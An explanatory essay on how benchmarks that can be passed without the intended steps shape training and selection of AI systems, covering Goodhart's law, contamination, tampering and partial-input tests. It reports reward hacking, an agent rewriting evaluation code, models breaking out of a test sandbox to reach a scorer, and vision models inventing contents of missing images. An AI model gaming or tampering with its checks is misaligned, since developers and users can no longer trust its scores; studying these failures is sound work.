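# How benchmarks that can be passed without the intended steps shape what AI systems learn

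## Benchmarks, targets and the steps a test is meant to require

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It might consist of a thousand photographs with a question about each, or several hundred bugs in real software for a system to fix. The designers pick tasks that they believe nobody can do well without certain steps, such as looking at the photograph, reading a document or checking a result. These are the intended steps. Many benchmarks still give full marks to systems that skip some of them. A shortcut is a way to get a passing score that leaves out an intended step.

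Shortcuts mislead the people who read the scores. They can also change the systems, because developers train models on similar tasks and keep the models that score best. This training and selection do nothing to preserve a step that earns no points.

### Graders, agents and the uses of a score

Developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development as a fairly cheap way to see whether a change has helped. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 critical studies and found that benchmarks are also central to how companies launch and market their models. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Regulators have come to rely on scores too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic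 risk. These uses put considerable pressure on scores, apart from any role benchmarks play in training.

The grader turns a system's output into that score. It can be a program that compares an answer with a stored one, a suite of software tests, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Outcome grading scores only the final answer or end state, while process grading scores how the system got there, with or without also scoring the result. Most automatic benchmarks grade outcomes, which takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but can fail good work or pass a system that skipped an intended step. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an error of the first kind, in which a run failed the evaluation as written although the model had found a better solution for the user. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu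 and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind an unearned pass, in which the grader gives full credit but the record of the run shows that the system did not earn it through the intended work.

Such records matter most for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a browser, and see the result of each action before choosing the next. A model that can only answer questions can skip a step, but an agent with a command line can also search the machine for the solution or edit the file that holds the tests.

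Scores enter training most directly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives the model a problem whose solution a program can check, such as an equation with a known answer. The model makes several attempts, the program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Over many problems, this can change a model's habits considerably. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, but the program often checks only the answer. A flawed derivation that happens to reach the right answer then receives the same reward as a sound one.

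If a check has a loophole, training can teach a model to exploit it. Getting a high score by exploiting how the score is computed, instead of doing the task as intended, is called reward hacking. NIST, the American standards institute, noted in 2025 that developers of leading models had begun to encounter it as they turned to reinforcement learning for tasks such as software development. Model selection is a simpler process, in which a team trains several versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one that scores best. No version learns from the test, but the test determines which version's habits, good or bad, reach the public.

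### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in a conference volume, lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, which she adapted from a line by Keith Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for distinguishing between students as everybody comes to expect it.

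The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a related law at about the same time, and arguably earlier. Campbell held that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. The second effect goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's cases was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much individual pupils improved on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this on the ground that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. This changed the lessons, and the scores stopped measuring what the children knew. Campbell's law fits AI benchmarks that feed into training better than Goodhart's does, because the worry there is about the behaviour that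 produces the score as well as the score itself.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal when the measure is optimized. The regressional form can arise from random error alone. If the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, selecting for a high M also selects for a large error. A laboratory that tests twenty equally good models and picks the top scorer has picked a lucky one, which will probably score lower on fresh questions. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest form to beat, since a statistician can estimate the error and discount for it. Both can be right, because the discount corrects the expected value without removing the noise.

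Extremal failures occur outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. A score on school mathematics may track mathematical ability closely among middling models, but when models all score above 97 per cent, the remaining differences may mostly reflect mistakes in the answer key. Causal failures occur when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automatic judge may learn to favour long answers, and a model trained against that judge will write longer answers that are no more informative.

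In the adversarial form, another agent with its own goals acts on the measure, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests that will grade it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", though they thought that later ones might be. Agents have since used such strategies. The word "adversarial" can suggest that the agent was hostile from the start, but Manheim and Garrabrant also use it for the cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and so gave people a motive to breed them. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests can likewise give it a motive to tamper with them, even if the model began with no aim opposed to the developer's.

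The four forms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. The forms also do not determine how much damage to expect. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not advance the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which is roughly how often the measure is very badly wrong. Harm is more likely when the tail is long.

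### When a score supports a claim

Suppose each question in a map-reading test shows a map with two marked towns and asks in which direction the second lies from the first. By an accident in how the designers drew the maps, nine answers in ten are "north". A program that always prints "north" would score 90 per cent, even if the maps were deleted. A score of 90 per cent is therefore no evidence that a system can read a map, even though each question is sound, the answer key is correct and the grader works as designed.

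In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) define protocol validity as the condition that a test procedure keeps the capability being tested necessary for success. A score supports a claim about that capability only while this condition holds. They framed the idea for an audit of agent benchmarks, and their definition of the procedure includes the system's environment, the information that reaches the system, the scoring rule and the method for verifying that the system earned the credit. A benchmark with good questions and a sensible metric can therefore still lack protocol validity if, for instance, the agent can open a folder that contains the solution.

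Read literally, "necessary" is too strict, since anyone can guess about a quarter of the answers on a four-option test, and people still use such tests. It is more practical to ask how much of the score a system could get without the capability. Where they have the data, Shao and colleagues estimate this by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it on the same task. The answer also depends on which system is tested. A stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed, so a benchmark can lose its protocol validity even if its files don't change.

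### Shortcuts, contamination and tampering

Discussions of gamed benchmarks often conflate three failures that the map test helps distinguish: shortcuts, contamination and tampering. The always-north program uses a shortcut. It has never seen the questions, but it exploits a regularity in the data that anyone could use. Contamination means that the answers reached the system. If a model's training text had included the whole test and its key, the model could recall that the answer to question 37 is "east" and score 100 per cent, which the always-north program cannot do. Tampering means interfering with the grader, as when an agent finds the script that marks the test and changes it to accept any answer.

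These failures need separate names mainly because each has a different remedy. A model that memorised the old maps will fail on a secret set of new ones, but a program that always answers "north" will still score well if north is too often the right answer on the new maps as well. To prevent that, the designers have to balance the answers. They can detect the problem beforehand with a partial-input test, in which they hide the maps and see how far the score falls. Neither new maps nor balanced answers will help if the agent can change the marking script.

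Contamination is hard to rule out. Verbatim copies of test questions are only the simplest case. *BAITBENCH* (2026) recounts that training data can contain near-duplicates of test items that a search for matching text will miss, and that a developer who repeatedly queries the same held-out test can end up fitting the system to it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. They list five kinds of contamination: the system may have encountered the question itself, the document behind it, the later event that settled it, or merely many questions on the same pattern, or it may pick up the answer during the test. They say a private test set prevents only the first kind.

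Contamination that involves a familiar pattern is very similar to a shortcut. If a model answers "north" because most maps in its training data ran north, Angulo and colleagues would call that contamination, but if it does so because the test favors that answer, the test is at fault. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Agents can also fetch an answer during a test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, such as disabling the checks in a software test. Angulo and colleagues separate the two by whether the act changed the information the system had about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer already fixed. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which sets agents to improve a language model by further training, reports an example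 of each. One public dataset included evaluation questions under the label "train", so an agent could use them as training data. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent rewrote the evaluation code to inflate its scores.

It is not always easy to establish how a model tried to bypass the steps a test is meant to require. In July 2026, models being tested on a cyber-security benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first said that the break-in had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack was aimed at the scorer.

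The validity of a score does not depend on whether the system meant to cheat. NIST judges an unintended solution by what the evaluator meant the task to measure, regardless of what the model understood. Luo and colleagues do look for intent, but they use it to separate deliberate exploitation from cases in which the grader was too weak.

### Three senses of efficiency

A system that skips a step looks efficient, but that word can be misleading. The always-north program passes with less work than a map reader, but the test gave no credit for doing less work. The saving is a by-product of the shortcut.

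Suppose that the map test also deducts a point for every hundred words of working. The designers may have good reason for this, since long reasoning takes time and money. But a system that works its way across the map now scores lower than one that gives the same answer without the work. The scoring rule, which already gave systems no reason to keep the step, now gives them a reason to drop it.

Some benchmarks test speed itself, such as a task to write the fastest possible sorting program. Cutting needless operations is then the skill the designers want to measure, but these benchmarks can still allow unintended shortcuts. Shao and colleagues describe a timing benchmark that ran the same inputs twice, once to warm up and once for measurement. The agent's code stored its results during the warm-up, so the benchmark timed a look-up of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Programmers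 routinely store results this way, but doing so would have gained the agent nothing if the benchmark had used fresh inputs for the measurement.

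## Why a step that earns no points stops being learned

A model may never learn an intended step from its training examples, reinforcement learning may make the step rarer, or the developer may release a version that lacks it. In each case, the outcome depends largely on how much the step adds to the score and how much extra work it requires. We can calculate this for the map test, a simple case in which the right answer is "north" nine times in ten.

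### Learning from examples

Language models, including those that accept images, first learn by prediction. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right one. Using base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and zero if it was 1.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a model loses by ignoring the image. For a question Q, an image V and an answer A, the best model that ignores V has an average loss only I(A;V|Q) higher than the best model that uses both Q and V. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much V reveals about A to someone who already knows Q.

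The proof is short. Suppose that answers occur with frequencies p and the model predicts frequencies r. Its average loss is then H(p) + KL(p‖r). The entropy H(p) is the uncertainty that no prediction can remove. The second term is a penalty for predicting the wrong frequencies, which is never negative and is zero only when r equals p. The best policy is therefore to predict the true frequencies. A model that uses both inputs can do this for every combination of question and image, which brings its average loss down to H(A|Q,V). A model that ignores the image can do it only for each question, and is left with H(A|Q). The difference is the conditional mutual information, by definition:

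H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q)

On the map test, the map determines the answer, so a perfect reader has no loss. The best non-reader gives "north" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other three directions 1/30. Its average loss is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(30), or about 0.63 bits per question. If all four directions were equally likely, it would lose 2 bits. The skew toward "north" therefore removes more than two thirds of the incentive to read the map. Most of the remaining incentive comes from the few maps with another answer, where the non-reader loses 4.9 bits each, compared with 0.15 bits when the answer is north. If those maps were removed from the training data as outliers, there would be no incentive left to read the map.

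The claim by Ahmed and colleagues that the training loss cannot identify whether a model uses the image is strictly true only when I(A;V|Q) is zero. When it is small but positive, as with the saving of 0.63 bits, the best model does use the image, and a model that ignores the image is only close to the best. The researchers acknowledge that their result does not show which of these models training will find. They suspect that training tends to find the one that ignores the image, because a heavily pretrained language model can already predict a good deal from the text, and they support this with experiments on blank and mismatched images.

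The examples may do little to train the model to read the map, but this loss doesn't penalize it for doing so.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning can supply such a reason, because it compares the rewards of whole attempts. Suppose that a model reads the map with probability p and otherwise prints "north". Let r(read) and r(north) be the average rewards of the two habits, after subtracting any costs. The model's average reward is

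J = p × r(read) + (1 − p) × r(north)

Training adjusts p through its log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the push on the log-odds is

dJ/dz = p(1 − p) × (r(read) − r(north))

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for any number of fixed strategies. Each strategy has an adjustable weight that rises or falls in proportion to the strategy's current share times the gap between its reward and the average reward. With two strategies, the push is twice that in the formula above, because both weights move, but its direction is the same.

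A perfect reader scores 1.0 on the map test and the "north" habit scores 0.9. At p = 0.5, the push towards reading is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. In a balanced setting, where north is right only a quarter of the time, the habit scores 0.25 and the push is 0.1875, which is 7.5 times as strong. If reading also incurs a penalty, such as points deducted for long working, any penalty above 0.1 turns the push on the map test negative, and training makes reading steadily rarer. In the balanced setting, training would still favour reading at any penalty below 0.75.

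A model that is not yet good at reading maps can score lower by reading them than by guessing, even if reading takes no extra effort. On the map test, a model that reads 85 per cent of maps correctly scores lower than one that always answers "north", so training on the test would eliminate the skill before it had developed. If the correct answers were evenly balanced among the directions, a model that read only 30 per cent of maps correctly would already score higher than one that always answered "north".

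Because of the factor p(1 − p), a step that the model takes in half its attempts gets about 25 times the push of a step that it takes in one attempt in a hundred. Under plain gradient ascent, a useful step that starts at one attempt in a thousand takes about nine times as long to reach one in two as a step that starts at one in a hundred. Other training algorithms behave differently. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that, when updates penalize departures from the previous model, each update adds an increment to the log-odds of success. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent yields the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which the log-odds between two strategies change at a rate equal to their difference in reward. A rare step can therefore recover faster than p(1 − p) suggests, but only if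 it earns more than the shortcut.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explain how Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, assigns credit when only final answers are rewarded. The model makes a group of attempts at one question, and each attempt earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

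A model might make eight attempts at a map question whose answer is north. Three read the map correctly, three print "north" without looking, and two try to read the map but get it wrong. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the six correct attempts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two failures each get −1.73. The attempts that never looked at the map get the same credit as those that read it correctly. Since both failures came from trying to read the map, the five reading attempts average −0.35, and training on these eight attempts pushes the model away from looking at maps.

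Wen and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same algorithm. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, p the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. They show that the expected advantage of sound reasoning is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so grading answers alone can encourage sound reasoning that nobody checks. They assume it does, which is reasonable for hard problems with many possible answers, where lucky guesses are rare. In the group of eight, however, α is 0.6 and β is 1. Even a perfect reader would gain nothing on that map, because α and β would both be 1, so any encouragement to read has to come from the one map in ten with a different answer.

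When the step and the shortcut earn the same reward, the outcome depends on the details of training. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training that penalizes departures from the original model. If such training reaches its optimum, equally rewarded answers keep their original odds relative to each other, so the ratio of the step to the shortcut does not change. Plain gradient ascent instead shifts the odds towards the more common route until every attempt passes. Suppose that 60 per cent of attempts at a question pass by the shortcut, 20 per cent pass by the careful route, and 20 per cent fail. The log-odds then shift towards the shortcut at a rate of (0.6 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.08. Barzdukas and colleagues prove the same tendency for whole strategies.

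### Selection by developers

Developers often use scores to choose between finished models, but also to decide which training data and tools to use and whether to add a stage that checks the answer. Suppose a checking stage adds a third of a percentage point on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. A score near 90 per cent has a standard error of about one point, so the team can't reliably detect the gain from a single run, but it can easily see the extra computation. A team that goes by the score may well remove the stage, even if it would prevent many mistakes on maps with more varied answers.

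*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models this as a game. An evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a way of choosing tasks, and a developer then builds the model it expects to score best. In the simulated version, a model has a fixed capacity to divide among several skills. Suppose that two skills, answering questions and checking the answers, matter equally to users, and that the squares of the two skill levels can add up to at most 1. If the published test scores only answering, the developer will choose a level of 1 for answering and 0 for checking, an average of 0.5. An even split, the best choice for users, puts both skills at about 0.71, so the average is also about 0.71. The developer's choice gets full marks on the test but is worth about 29 per cent less to users.

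Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter. They consider a model that does not come top on the published tasks, and suppose that it excels at an omitted task important enough to outweigh the rest. Society would have preferred that model, but the developer had no reason to build it. Because this is a worst-case argument, it does not establish that any particular benchmark does harm. The proof concerns missing tasks, but a developer has just as little reason to invest in a step that the grader ignores.

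The proposed remedy is to draw the tasks at random from a hidden pool. In the example with two skills, a developer who thinks the test is equally likely to score either one will choose the even split. But a developer who is 90 per cent sure that the test will score answering should choose levels of about 0.99 and 0.11, which average only 0.55.

Secrecy also becomes less effective as developers see more of the tasks. If each round of testing reveals k of N tasks, Truong and colleagues derive a bound on the loss after t rounds that grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With ten tasks a round and 400 in total, this fraction is about 2 per cent after one round and 50 per cent after forty. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator continually corrected the gaps in the test's coverage. The worst results came from revealing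 many tasks and updating the test slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. They also note that secret tests are harder for the public to audit.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides evidence about real developers. The researchers compared 56 language models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on similar tasks, without using the test questions. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

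The researchers conclude that the newer models had mostly had more practice at the kind of task in the tests. Several developers had deliberately added instructions or question-and-answer material to their pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 also used benchmark scores to choose among mixtures of training data, which can favor test-like material even if nobody sets out to include it. The newer models are unlikely to have simply memorized the questions, because in a further experiment on two other benchmarks, they had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

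Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this practice as misconduct, and they recommend giving all models the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Their results show that decisions about training can produce a large lead on a benchmark, and that older models can catch up after a little extra training. The results do not show that the newer models had lost any skill.

### Shortcuts that the model never tries

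The reward formula suggests an objection to this account. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, so if a model always performs the step (1 − p = 0), training does not push it towards the shortcut, however much reward the shortcut would earn.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that this often protects models in practice. They gave models arithmetic puzzles, which the models could solve honestly or pass by altering the puzzle or the code that checked the answer. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzles.

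The protection was fragile. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2 per cent of these solutions used the shortcut. They were in the set because the researchers, following common practice, had kept every solution that passed the check. Several of the models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, because the examples had led them to use the shortcut just often enough for it to be rewarded and reinforced. Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat.

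The objection is probably weaker for omissions than for tampering. A model has to try an unusual action to rewrite a checking program, but it can skip a step just by answering a little too soon, which is likely to happen now and then when it samples many attempts at each question.

### Tasks that still need the step

Developers train models on many kinds of task, and the shortcut may score poorly on some of them. Suppose a model loses 0.2 points for reading a map. Reading earns 0.1 points less than answering "north" on the lopsided maps, but 0.55 more on balanced maps. If the model has one habit for both, training favours reading as long as the lopsided maps make up less than about 85 per cent of the mixture.

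Li and colleagues tested a similar idea with 64 multiplication problems and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5 per cent, because that answer was penalized on the other 63 problems. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share rose to 16 per cent.

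The rise from 13 to 16 per cent was within the margin of error, but at the next higher learning rate the share grew by 60 percentage points. At the two highest rates, training increased even the errors that only one problem accepted. Training still favoured widely accepted errors over these at every learning rate at which it was stable, and the difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. A mixture of tasks can therefore protect a step if most of them penalize skipping it, but it may spread the shortcut if most of them tolerate it.

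This protection also depends on the model carrying a habit over from one task to another. Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which that fails. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two personas, Alice and Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 per cent, but reduced accuracy on the B questions from 40 per cent to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. The researchers planted this split deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it. Still, a model that can distinguish tasks that check a step from tasks that don't could keep the step only where it is checked.

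### Steps that the task does not need

Designers can also be wrong about which steps a task requires. A pupil can multiply correctly without writing out the working, and a model that likewise skips an unnecessary step saves time and money, which is an improvement. Ahmed and colleagues' result covers the extreme case, in which I(A;V|Q) is zero and the best possible answer does not depend on the image.

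That quantity depends on the set of questions, however. It is 0.63 bits for the lopsided maps and 2 bits for the balanced ones, even though reading a map is the same skill in both. A step that a benchmark doesn't require may still be essential when the system is used.

The most direct evidence comes from cases where the shortcut and the step give different answers. The always-north program does nearly as well as a perfect reader on the original maps, but it fails on every map where the answer isn't north. A pupil who can multiply mentally will do as well on new numbers as on the old ones. A step is unnecessary for a given use if the system's score stays as high without it in all the conditions of that use, including rare ones. But if the score drops sharply when some regularity in the test disappears, the system had only found a shortcut.

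*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trains models with one prompt that asks them to reason before they answer and another that asks for only the answer. If the models trained to answer directly score just as well on new problems, then written reasoning was not necessary for that score. A model trained to reason could still be using its reasoning, since the two models may solve the problems differently.

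Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study checkers that accept some wrong answers. The reward depends only on how many answers the checker accepts, not on how many of those are right. Training would therefore produce the same record whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, and no method that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases, even with access to every attempt, every reward and the model's weights. The proof assumes no outside knowledge of which answers are correct. Once someone audits a sample of the accepted answers, training can use the results to make errors rarer and correct answers more common. The same logic applies to skipped steps if an answer counts as correct only when the model has performed the step. The omission will not show up in the rewards, but a person who reads some of the attempts may notice it.

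Some steps matter only rarely. A nurse who confirms a patient's identity before giving a drug will nearly always find the right patient, so skipping the check usually leads to the same result. If one patient in a thousand is the wrong one, a test with 200 randomly chosen cases has about an 82 per cent chance of including no such patient, and a system that never checks could then get full marks.

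## Questions answered without the passage or image they ask about

Many tests give a system two inputs, such as a passage and a question about it, on the assumption that it needs both. A partial-input test checks this by removing one. Researchers did this with several language tests in 2018 and 2019 and found that systems could still answer some of the questions. More recent work has found the same weakness in tests of image understanding, including medical ones.

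### Early language tests

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise might be "Two dogs are running through a field." The system must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The intended step is to compare the two sentences. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis of each kind.

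Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 per cent of the SNLI test correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 per cent. On MultiNLI, a later dataset drawn from more varied writing, the classifier scored about 53 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for always choosing the most common label.

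The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or said that somebody was sleeping. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose, and for an entailed one, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their worked example described the two dogs in a field as animals outdoors.

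Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar check on ten datasets. Their model, which was given only the hypothesis, did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets. On one of these it scored 87 per cent, above the best published result of 81 per cent for systems given both sentences. On the other four datasets it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the weakness was common but not inherent in the task.

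Gururangan and colleagues also divided the SNLI test into easy examples, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93 per cent on the easy examples and 73 per cent on the hard ones. Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily fix the dataset. For instance, if the designers removed every contradiction that contained the word "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a clue to them. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such clues across the classes instead.

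A year later, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) investigated what models had learned in place of inference. They suspected that models treated a hypothesis as true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. They therefore built a test called HANS, in which the rule gives the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

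All four models scored well on MultiNLI. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the rule gave the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10 per cent when it didn't, where guessing would give 50. One of the four, BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored zero on sentences that swapped subject and object, although other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects. Its training had apparently done too little to make it use that ability here. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe.

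In tests of longer reading, some questions could be answered without all the paragraphs they were meant to require. HotpotQA gives a system ten paragraphs and a question that is meant to require two of them. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The system is supposed to find the animal in one paragraph and its old name in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a system can find the old name there without using the other paragraph.

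In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that read each paragraph separately and could not combine them. It scored 67 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer, while the best published system scored about 70. They also tested graduate students on a sample of these linked questions. Students missing one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82, compared with 87 for others who had all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues examined 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both steps.

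They then replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead their model. Its score fell from 67 to 47, but rose to 60 after they retrained it on similar material. The misleading paragraphs had lowered the original model's score without making the second step necessary.

### How a partial-input test works

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, and trains and tests a new model on what remains. If the model does clearly better than guessing, some of the benchmark can be solved in an unintended way.

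With today's large models, researchers often skip the training and ask the questions without the image or passage. This is quicker, but it finds only clues the model can already use. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a "blind" model on the text of the test itself, one portion at a time, and scoring it on the questions held back. On VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates, this raised a small model's blind score by 17.9 points, a weakness that testing without training would have largely missed. On MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, the training added little, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the image.

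A benchmark with a low blind score can still be passed without the intended steps. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A model that saw both sentences could get every answer right without understanding either, while a model that saw only one could do no better than chance. They also found a real example in SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent. Adding the last noun of the premise, which would be of little use to a person, raised the score to 74.6 per cent and solved 15 per cent of the examples that had counted as hard. A one-sentence test would also miss the word-matching rule in HANS, because a system has to see both sentences to match their words.

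### Images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested how several leading models respond when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, asking, for example, what kind of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and sent them with no image attached. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a response that does neither.

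Every model the researchers tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When they added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The responses could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Models also invented different answers to the same question. When asked to identify the tissue in a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

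The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to make a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. Overall, the model reported diseases much more often than normal findings. The diseases included heart attacks and melanomas, which call for urgent action. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the rates do not show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use, though a failed upload could produce much the same situation.

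Whether a model invents an answer about a missing image can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Hearsay* (2026), a follow-up with three frontier models, found that Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 per cent of responses when asked about a missing picture of a "skin mole", but refused every time when the prompt said "skin lesion". Some responses contained a note that there was no image but still gave a diagnosis in the field provided, so a program that reads only that field would miss the warning.

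### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then gave four of the most capable models available in late 2025 six well-known benchmarks with the images or video frames removed. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, each kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy it had with images. The proportion ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across the benchmarks, and was generally highest on the medical ones.

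These percentages include correct answers that a model could get by guessing. The radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, had 430 yes-or-no questions in this test. A model that scored 80 per cent with the images and guessed at random without them would score about 50 per cent, keeping more than 60 per cent of its accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored about 48 per cent without images and 76 per cent with them, so it kept 63 per cent of its score. But each question had four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-5.1 kept about 45 per cent of its advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose makers had tried to filter out questions that a text-only model could solve.

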